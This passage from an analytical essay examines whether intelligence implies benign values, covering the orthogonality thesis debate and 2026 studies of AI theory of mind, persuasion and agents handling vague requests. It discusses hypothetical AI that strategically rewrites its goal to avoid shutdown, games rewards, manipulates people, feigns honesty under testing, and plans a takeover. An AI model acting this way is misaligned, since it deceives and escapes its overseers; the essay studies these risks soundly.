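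Calling the dispute merely verbal is a little unfair to Mitchell, however. Her articles also claim that getting things done in the human world depends on common sense and social judgement, which is true or false however "intelligence" is defined. A reader commenting on the Munk Debates post identified the gap in her argument better. The reader agreed that a capable AI could probably tell what people mean by their instructions from what they literally say, but Mitchell seemed to assume that it would also correct its own core goals where they differed from what its makers intended. It might not, just as a person may learn that his parents wanted him to have different goals and still keep his own.

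### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The defenders' general answer to the package view is the orthogonality thesis. Most later writers use the version in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

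The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

Bostrom finds some support in David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about human welfare without acquiring a desire to promote it. But Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs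 and desires.

Bostrom deals similarly with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and such a being can be dangerous whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

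Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims much less than people often think. He explains in a footnote that it is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked. It also doesn't establish how likely any combination of intelligence and goals is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible from the claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. Bostrom's thesis is the first.

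Bostrom does make a claim about likelihood in the same paper, when he says that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. But that claim is about engineering, and a change in how people build AI could make it false without affecting the thesis.

A critic can accept the thesis and still predict that engineers will avoid building the machines in these scenarios, but anyone who calls the scenarios self-refuting has to reject the thesis.

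### Whether a machine would rethink its goal

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon say that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true when read charitably, but in different senses of "intelligence". The first premise needs general intelligence, meaning the human kind and more of it. The second needs only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal without reflecting on that goal. If so, the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises.

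Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. If it means general intelligence, they find orthogonality hard to believe. People reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and somebody brought up to care only about counting sand could think it over and stop. A machine whose abilities greatly exceed ours should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, chess programs already have a superhuman amount of it and threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask what would make such a program take anything else into account.

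The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon within months, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He quotes their example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Risk theorists expect the machine to work out that it could bribe its opponent with money from a bank robbery, and that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also work out that killing everyone is bad, or that it should reconsider its goal. They find it arbitrary to assume that it would have only the first kind of thought.

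Häggström answers that the machine can have all of these thoughts, but considering a proposition is different from accepting it. Whether the machine accepts that killing everyone has "negative utility", other things being equal, depends on what that means. If it means fewer games of Go won, the proposition is false, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe something false. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine may well agree and go on as before, because its goal is to win at Go and every step of its reasoning, including the robbery, serves that goal. Häggström concludes that the risk argument needs only instrumental intelligence, if there is enough of it and it covers enough of the world.

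That last condition helps the critic with P2. Müller and Cannon suggest that instrumental ability on a superintelligent scale would require understanding agents and their intentions. It is hard to see how a machine could plan a bribe without that understanding. But the machine would then understand people because it needs to outmaneuver them, which does not support P3.

Häggström also explains why reflection would rarely lead a machine to drop its goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, its standard is still the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is nearly always worse. He allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser switches to preserving ecosystems, and promise 10¹⁷ paperclips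 if the maximiser does. The maximiser would then switch, because switching would lead to more paperclips.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe less exotic cases. In one, a paperclip machine with about human-level intelligence predicts that its programmers may switch it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its own goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because this gets it more paperclips than being switched off would. Intelligence can therefore lead a machine to care about people, but only if others can at least partly observe its goal, and only while they have the power to hurt or help it. Miller and colleagues say that an AI far more powerful than everyone around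 it would have no such reason to change its goal.

Häggström's account of reflection assumes that the machine has one fixed final goal by which it judges everything else. Müller and Cannon could reject this assumption. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligence couldn't see past paperclips, Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never really been its final goal. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular. He also doubts whether people have final goals. A machine with a loose collection of aims, like a person's, might well revise them on reflection, but not necessarily for the better, since a machine that began with kind aims could give them up.

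Intelligence might guarantee good values if there is an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to obey. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it, but he accepts that most of his reasoning fails if it is true. The views involved have substantial support among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it.

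Dung argues that internalism gives less protection than it seems to, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said killing was wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that its moral judgement had not been sincere, but that would not make the machine less intelligent or prevent the deaths. Even the full Tall Order wouldn't establish P3, which is about what people want. Häggström points out that if the true morality told us only to maximise pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might replace human beings with an arrangement of matter that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

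### Goals too complex to write down

Another argument for the package view starts from a claim that defenders themselves insist on, that nobody can write human values out in code. Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) extends the claim to paperclips. Programmers would have to decide whether a staple counts as a paperclip, or a clip twenty nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it would snap in use. They would also have to decide whether a clip still counts if it could never hold paper together because the machine has already turned all the paper and people into clips. If a paperclip has to be potentially useful, the maximiser becomes much less threatening. Programmers couldn't answer all such questions in advance, so a machine with any but the simplest goal would have to learn what its goal is.

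It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. Learning requires a standard of correctness, and if a machine corrects its goal by some further standard, then meeting that standard was its real goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. People often begin with a vague aim, such as a good life, and make it more definite by fitting it with their other aims and beliefs. He suggests that a machine would do the same, and tries to show that this would lead it to ethics.

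The machine's aims would first have to stay consistent over time. Petersen borrows a version of Parfit's example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagines a woman called Hortense with the same indifference to future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. A good planner would avoid this conflict with itself by making sure its later selves shared its aims. Software that can copy and alter itself has no sharp line between a later self and a descendant, so the machine would come to see itself as one stage in a series of agents with a common goal.

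Petersen then extends the series backwards to include the machine's human designers as earlier stages, so what they wanted bears on what its goal is. There is no sharp boundary between their aims and other people's either, so the machine ends up trying to reconcile everybody's goals. He says this is at least very close to ethical reasoning, and it would lead the paperclip maximiser to settle on making useful paperclips.

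The argument is weakest where it moves from a machine's successors to its predecessors. A machine has a practical reason to care whether its successors share its goal, since they will be making the paperclips, but it has no such reason to adopt its predecessors' wishes. Those wishes are excellent evidence of what "paperclip" was supposed to mean, but that evidence settles the machine's goal only if it already aims to do what its predecessors meant. According to P3, a machine built to serve people would have that aim, so the argument assumes what the critic needs it to prove.

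Coherence removes conflicts between aims but doesn't make the aims good. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Petersen admits that his argument doesn't cover a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly, such as making paperclips of a particular alloy, shape and size. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes the earlier paper as the best comfort he could concoct, though "pretty cold".

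### Values as a guide to what is relevant

Most of these writers had an imaginary machine in mind, but in August 2026 Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, applied the package view to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn by predicting the next words in enormous quantities of human writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that they absorb human values together with human knowledge, and that an intelligence without values wouldn't work.

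Heylighen starts from biology. An animal that tastes something bitter spits it out before the poison can kill it. Without taste, natural selection would do this filtering by killing the animals that swallow. Heylighen thinks values in general are filters of this kind, which pick out the few features of a situation that deserve attention. An agent without values would face the frame problem, which is the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant.

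By Heylighen's figures, a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰ or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰ forms, or 10²⁰⁰⁰. No computer could check them all. A language model doesn't have to, because its training leads it directly to continuations that are plausible in the context, and Heylighen says that what is plausible in human writing already reflects what the writers valued. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will consider alloys and machinery. It won't propose using human flesh, even if that would work, because nothing in its training makes this a plausible next step.

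He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, and that a machine that judged every step by its effect on one overriding goal would have too much to consider. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to account for termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, and then all the ways its remedies might interfere with one another.

Even if Heylighen is right that any intelligence needs values to guide its search, it doesn't follow that it needs human values. In one of his own examples, a bat uses echolocation to distinguish insects to approach, obstacles to avoid and empty space. This is a good solution to the bat's frame problem, and it takes no account of the insects' interests. His chess example also fails to show that the values must be human. As Petersen describes it, the program AlphaZero started with only the rules and played against itself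 for a few hours. It learned to value its queen because keeping the queen usually helps to win, but it would sacrifice her whenever that won the game. AlphaZero therefore coped with those 10⁸⁸ sequences by using values it had derived from winning. Petersen suggests that relevance must ultimately depend on an agent's own goals. For a paperclip maximiser, iron ore, cheap electricity and anyone about to switch it off would be relevant.

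Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and that acting in the open world takes a far richer set of filters, which so far only evolution and human culture have supplied. That is a fair point about where a machine can get its filters today. But a machine that learns from human writing what matters to people has learned a fact about them, which it could use to serve or manipulate them.

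Many generals and company directors have done great harm, although none has ever listed every possible obstacle. The argument about obstacles wrongly implies that they couldn't have. Like them, a machine could use rules of thumb and settle for a plan that was good enough.

Heylighen is more persuasive about what language models do by default. Human writing mostly condemns murder, and a system that imitates it will tend to do the same. But he overstates this when he says that the training texts are highly unlikely to include criminal plans. Crime novels and court reports are full of them, and a system that predicts text has to be able to continue a murderer's lines as well as a detective's. He also describes a model that tries to keep a user from being fired by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent this by training models to refuse, but that training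 would be unnecessary if the values a model absorbed from text reliably kept unethical steps out of its plans.

After language models have learned to predict text, they also go through further training, much of which rewards them for scoring well on some measure. Dung argues that this kind of training fits the orthogonality thesis, because a system can learn to pursue almost any reward its developers define. Game-playing systems, for example, have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. If it couldn't, intelligence that broad would put some limit on the goals a system could have.

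These objections still allow a more modest conclusion, that a system which gets its intelligence from human writing also gets a great deal of information about human values and some tendency to respond as a decent writer would. This strengthens P2 considerably and suggests that Bostrom's remark about simple goals being easier to build than humanlike ones fits language models badly. For P3, it provides a favourable starting point that later training could strengthen or weaken.

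### People who understand and do not care

A confidence trickster who befriends a lonely widow may understand what she wants better than her own children do. He knows that she wants company, is ashamed of needing it and won't tell anyone about the money, and he uses this to empty her bank account. Nobody would blame his behaviour on a lack of common sense. Häggström gives the cruder example of a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for his next dose.

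Philosophers discuss a more extreme figure, the amoralist, who can say correctly what morality requires but feels no inclination to do it. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples. But he also reports an argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who uses evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths to suggest that people learn to respond to moral and non-moral features of the world in connected ways, so that losing one ability would impair the other. If the same held for machines, a highly intelligent one would normally be good at moral thinking. Dung accepts that it might be, but replies that a machine could write the best papers in ethics and still not care about doing what they recommend.

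The trickster is a better example for the defenders than the psychopath, because he can be psychologically normal. He may be a loving father who understands the widow as well as he understands his children but doesn't care about her in the same way. This kind of selective indifference is common, and it is compatible with every human attribute on Mitchell's list.

The man who understands the widow and robs her wants money, comfort and perhaps admiration. These are ordinary human goals, so he is no evidence that a mind could care about nothing except paperclips. But his example does show that understanding a person doesn't by itself make anyone serve her, which is all the defenders need from it.

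P3, however, is about a machine built to serve people, and the trickster was never meant to serve widows. A closer comparison would be a trustee whom the widow's family chose and paid to look after her money, and who knows exactly what she would want but steals the money anyway. Such trustees exist, so selection and instruction don't always produce the intended motive. But the family could only interview the trustee and check his references, while engineers can test a machine thousands of times and alter it after each failure. This gives them a much better chance of getting an honest machine, provided that they can use the tests to distinguish it from one that has learned to appear honest.

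## How well current AI systems understand what people mean

According to P2, a machine able to overpower humanity would understand what people want. Nobody has built such a machine, but researchers have tested how well existing systems understand people. P2 is a reasonable forecast if that understanding improves along with technical skill, but it needs more support if technical skill can improve much faster.

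"Understanding people" covers three abilities, and some have been tested more than others. Many tests check whether a system can predict what people will think and do, and a growing number check whether it can handle unclear instructions. There is little evidence on whether it can tell what people would endorse after reflection.

### Predicting what people think and do

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The best-known test is the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child then has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the child must distinguish what Sally believes from what is true.

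Language models began to pass such tests a few years ago. In 2024 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models solved them about as often as young children do, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a broader 2024 comparison, in which GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better than them at understanding irony and other non-literal remarks.

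The psychologist Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that trivial changes to the stories made an earlier model, GPT-3, fail. For instance, a misleading label on a bag won't fool anyone if the bag is transparent, but the model could miss this. It may have been repeating the usual answer. Psychologists have published these stories for decades, so the models had probably seen many versions in training. Researchers call this problem contamination.

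To guard against contamination, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes and tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which all reason in writing before they answer. The models handled most of the changes well, but nearly all of them failed on two of the seven. In one of the failed stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. It probably missed that a flower lying on a suitcase is in plain view, so Adu would see it when he came back. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. If so, the model's mistake is about the layout of the room, and it may still understand Adu well enough.

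There were only fourteen altered stories, and answering questions about a story is fairly passive. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) set a more active task in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. The player had to give characters particular beliefs by controlling what each of them saw, which it did by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. The goal might be for Liam to believe correctly that Ava was in the break room, or to hold a false belief about what Ava believed.

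Six models attempted 600 of these tasks, and 40 people recruited online attempted 15 each. GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time and was the only model to outperform the people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did roughly as well as they did. GPT-5's results varied more with the setting than people's did, even though a puzzle set in a hospital had the same structure as one set at a wedding reception. The characters were much simpler than real people, since they went where the player sent them and believed what they saw.

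*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which the opponent adapted to the player. In each round, an employee decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. People and language models played the employee against a program designed to anticipate what the employee expected. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 did about as well as a group of 67 people, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse. GPT-5 did better than the human players in a version of rock-paper-scissors with opponents of varying sophistication.

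The weaker models improved greatly when the researchers had them predict the employer's move before choosing their own, and GPT-4.1 reached the human level. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance, yet both models earned more than before. So a good score in this game doesn't prove that the player understood its opponent.

The gap between the best models and the rest was even wider when models had to coordinate. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two players a profession each and had them choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. If one player knows both professions and the other knows only her own, the sensible choice is the word that fits the less informed player's profession, because she cannot accommodate her partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that word nearly every time, while most of the other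 13 models, many of them small, did so in only 20 to 30 per cent of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the scenarios, which may have helped it. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

These results give P2 limited support, because more capable language models are generally better at tracking what others know. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that Trott and colleagues found the same trend across 41 openly available models. But many tests in this field have no human participants. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) lists many such evaluations, in which models answer fixed questions about invented characters.

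### Changing people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

The AI shifted opinions more than any group of human persuaders. Its advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 5.6 over the winners of an online persuasion tournament. Its advantage over elite debaters, including four world champions, was 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking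 to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with less than 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The rest of the study suggests that the AI did not understand people better than the debaters did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

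So the AI won largely by saying more. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a longer list of arguments may be more likely to include one that convinces a particular listener. A persuader with 37 arguments has less need to predict which one will work. Even so, the slowed-down AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, which takes considerable social skill, at least in writing.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, they found that the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

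### Knowing the answer and using it

The AI researchers Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively to achieve practical goals. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2022), they argue that knowing a vast number of obvious facts is different from using the right one at the right moment. They wrote before ChatGPT, and their claim that no AI system had shown serious general common sense is now out of date. But the distinction still matters for theory of mind, because a model might have information about what somebody believes and fail to use it.

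*SimpleToM* (2024) tested this with two-sentence stories. For example, a shopper might take a sealed carton of sour milk to the till. Models had to say whether she knew the milk was sour, predict what she would do, and then judge whether her behaviour was reasonable. They were nearly always right about what the character knew, but often wrong on the other two questions. The best model at judging behaviour, DeepSeek R1, was right 65.8 per cent of the time.

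Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three fairly small models to find the cause. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly identified what characters knew in 99.4 per cent of the stories but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9 per cent. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The model may have been predicting what somebody who knew the whole story would do. Adding a reminder of the character's state of mind raised its score to 63.2 per cent, so much of the failure came from not applying information it could already identify.

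A critic of the risk scenarios might say that only small, old models have this defect, and there is some evidence for that. In the study by Slater and colleagues, GPT-5 was about as good at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about them. But *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for recent models. The study teamed models up in a simulated house, where each had private information and could send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models completed any task on all three attempts, though on average they correctly answered 45 per cent of direct questions about what their teammates knew.

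That comparison exaggerates the gap, because it sets success on all three attempts against an average. The gap is still large when Gemini Pro's success on the hard tasks is measured per attempt, at 6.7 per cent, against the 63.3 per cent of questions it answered. But the program that generated the hard tasks worked mostly from examples of tasks that models had already failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini Pro was better at acting (39.2 per cent) than at answering (27.5 per cent). So a model's test answers are not a reliable measure of its practical ability, and they can overstate or understate it.

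These failures are about using knowledge of other people to predict them or coordinate with them. They aren't evidence of whether a model would do what people want, which is the subject of P3.

### Requests with something missing

Pinker's robot fails on an instruction that any adult would understand. Researchers now test AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) on requests that leave out important details.

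*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio and setting permissions on a directory, each written in seven versions. One version gave full instructions. In the others, the goal, the context or the restrictions on what the agent might do were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the intended task and obeyed all the intended restrictions.

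| Version of the request | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

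The zero in the last row is partly due to the scoring, because agents failed if they broke any restriction, and nobody had told them what the restrictions were. A sensible new employee might guess some of these rules, such as leaving other people's passwords alone, but probably not all of them. Without scores for people given the same requests, it is hard to say how much of the failure is the agents' fault.

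The ambiguous restrictions are more informative because they gave the agents some warning. In a scheduling task, for example, the request ruled out clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions made certain profile tools sound like a normal part of the job. Agents finished most tasks of this type but broke an intended restriction in more than half of the runs.

A careful assistant will ask when it isn't sure what somebody wants. In three of the harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only about 10 per cent of runs with a flawed request, and in the fourth they asked in 26.6 per cent. Every harness used the same models, so how often an agent asks depends partly on the software around it, and a failure to ask doesn't prove that the model missed the problem.

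Asking questions also didn't help the agents in this experiment, because nobody replied. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of a reply by giving each run in which the agent asked a question the average score for the same task with full instructions. By that estimate, replies would raise the success rate with a missing goal from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent, still less than half the rate with full instructions.

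*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which concerns AI agents that do research for a user, sorts replies to vague requests into three kinds. An agent may ask a question, state an assumption and carry on, or show no sign of having noticed that the request was vague. A busy person would often prefer the stated assumption. The third kind of reply is more worrying, though the agent may have noticed the vagueness and guessed without saying so.

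Guessing can do damage when an agent controls live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used set-ups of coding agents on 69 groups of tasks based on real incidents in live software services. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instruction left it unclear. Cues about how far the damage could spread had only a weak effect on their actions. A person who had understood the request would presumably have taken more care when more damage was possible.

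Developers can train agents to ask for clarification more often. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained with its method asked a question in response to 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95 per cent of all cases. The second figure matters because an agent that always asked would get a perfect score on the first. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that models vary widely in how they seek clarification, and that one recent benchmark penalises both needless questions and failures to ask.

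None of this suggests that a current model would lift the maitre d' over its head. Agents given full instructions nearly always obeyed the restrictions. They have trouble when the instruction doesn't determine what the person meant. In those cases, a more intelligent reader would also need more information, or the sense to ask for it.

### What people would endorse

Nobody knows what humanity would endorse on reflection, so researchers can only compare models with the moral judgements people express. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models had little success in matching the results of global surveys. The models understated the moral differences between countries and rated most topics as more acceptable than the people surveyed did. Neither larger models nor multilingual ones were noticeably better, although this may not hold for systems released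 since.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested models on moral dilemmas in several languages. In English, Russian and Chinese, models were more likely to permit an action if the wording appealed to care or fairness, and less likely if it appealed to loyalty, authority or sanctity. Their verdicts were only inconsistently related to the values of native speakers who had judged dilemmas in the same language.

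However, a model's own verdicts are a poor measure of how well it knows other people's. An anthropologist can predict what a village will condemn without condemning it herself. P2 requires only accurate prediction, so a model that gives a liberal American's answers in every language might still meet it if it can predict what a conservative Indonesian would say.

Better predictions of survey answers wouldn't settle the matter either, because people answer surveys quickly and may change their minds. In the persuasion study, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after discussing it with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human persuader. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and most of the AI's effect disappeared within months. A participant could have held one opinion before the conversation,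 another straight after it and a third the following year. Even correct predictions of all three wouldn't show which to treat as what the person really wants.

### Technical skill without people

AI systems other than language models can have great technical skill without any knowledge of people. Examples include the chess program AlphaZero and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Working out a protein's shape can take a laboratory months, but AlphaFold contains no information about the scientists who use its results. As Brachman and Levesque point out, AI had its greatest successes in narrow fields such as Go.

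A critic can reply that these systems are too narrow to overpower anybody, so P2 doesn't apply to them. The harder test is whether a system with broad abilities could be as lopsided. Language models are the only candidates so far, and their technical progress has been rapid. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems assembled by the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026.

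That figure and the low scores on vague requests don't show that AI systems are now better at mathematics than at understanding what people mean. None of the studies of understanding described above tested Astra, and percentages from different tests don't share a scale. Unlike most mathematics problems, a request with no goal in it may also have no correct response.

*AM-Bench* allows a fairer comparison because the same models attempted the same tasks with and without full instructions. Of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full instructions but came fourth and fifth on the flawed requests. Sol succeeded in 17.0 per cent of those runs, compared with 24.8 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The order stayed the same when Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answering the agents' questions. This unevenness is real but modest, and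 it could reflect differences in working habits as much as in comprehension.

Other results suggest the opposite. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the strongest general models of their time, and each ranked first in tests of social reasoning. De Haan and colleagues also found that Claude did better on the altered stories when its written reasoning was switched on. Developers encourage that kind of reasoning by training models on problems with checkable answers, many in mathematics and programming, so some of the benefit of technical training seems to carry over to questions about people.

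This fits Mitchell's view that general intelligence comes as a package, but it would also be expected if language models understand people simply because they learned from what people wrote. If the second explanation is right, the link could weaken in a system that learned mainly by trial and error in mathematics, code or biology. The tests can't show which explanation is right, because every broadly capable system they cover was first trained on human text.

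### Whether danger requires understanding people

How well a dangerous machine would need to understand people depends on how it did harm. Persuasion seems to require the most understanding, since it works by changing people's minds. Yet much of the AI's advantage in the persuasion study came from speed and volume. A machine could gain influence over people partly by outproducing them, even if it understood them no better than a good debater does.

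Hacking often requires less understanding of what people mean. To find a flaw in a program, an attacker has to understand what the program does, which may differ from what its author meant it to do. Some attacks do depend on people, such as a forged email that persuades an employee to reveal a password. But the attacker only needs a good guess about how the employee will behave and doesn't need to know what she would endorse.

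Biological design requires even less social understanding. Whether a pathogen spreads depends on cells, immune systems and how often people come into contact. But somebody would have to obtain materials, make the pathogen and release it without arousing suspicion. If a human did all that, it would be misuse, whereas a machine doing it would have to predict how suppliers, inspectors and police would behave.

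Doing enormous harm is also easier than staying in control afterwards. A machine that released a pathogen might need to fool a few people for a few weeks, while one that tried to overpower humanity and stay in control would have to foresee how governments, companies and armies would respond. P2 is therefore more plausible for a lasting takeover than for a single catastrophe, and a takeover mainly requires the burglar's kind of understanding.

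## Whether a machine that knows what we want would do it

Even if any machine able to overpower humanity would understand what people want, as P2 says, the critics still need P3, the premise that a machine built to serve people would act on that understanding. Many critics think P3 hardly needs an argument. Rob Bensinger, who answered Loosemore in 2013, quotes one who says a superintelligence must know that "make paperclips" means making them without killing anyone. The critic adds that if it knows what you really mean, you can fix the problem by programming it to make paperclips in the way you mean.

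Bensinger agrees that the machine would know. His objection is to how easy the programming sounds.

### An accurate picture and a goal

He imagines a man who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that the machine can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, because then it wouldn't be a superintelligence, and that it can't hate him, because nobody built it to. The man concludes that the disaster is impossible, but he has overlooked the possibility that the machine understood him and didn't care.

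Superintelligence does imply an accurate picture of the world, and Bensinger expects that picture to include human values, perhaps in more detail than people could supply themselves. But a machine also needs some way of ranking outcomes, and the accuracy of its picture doesn't determine the ranking. (This is the orthogonality thesis applied to a machine that knows people well.)

To see the difference, suppose a machine has three plans to choose from. For each one, it has predicted how much people would approve (negative numbers mean disapproval) and how much pleasure its instruments would measure.

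| Plan | Predicted approval | Measured pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Better medicine | +10 | 40 |
| Dopamine drip | −100 | 95 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the machine's goal is to maximise measured pleasure, it compares the pleasure scores of 40, 95 and 0 and picks the drip, which scores 95. If you ask whether people want the drip, it correctly reports an approval score of −100. All its understanding of people is in the approval column, which doesn't affect its choice.

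A better understanding of what people want wouldn't change the machine's choice. If an earlier version had predicted an approval of +60 for the drip, correcting that figure to −100 would greatly improve its understanding of people, but it would still choose the drip. It would choose medicine if it learned that brains get used to dopamine and that the drip would score only 30 for pleasure. So only evidence about pleasure makes a difference to what it does.

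The example shows that a machine can understand an intention without being motivated to act on it, but not that anyone who set out to serve people would build such a machine.

### Giving the machine its goal

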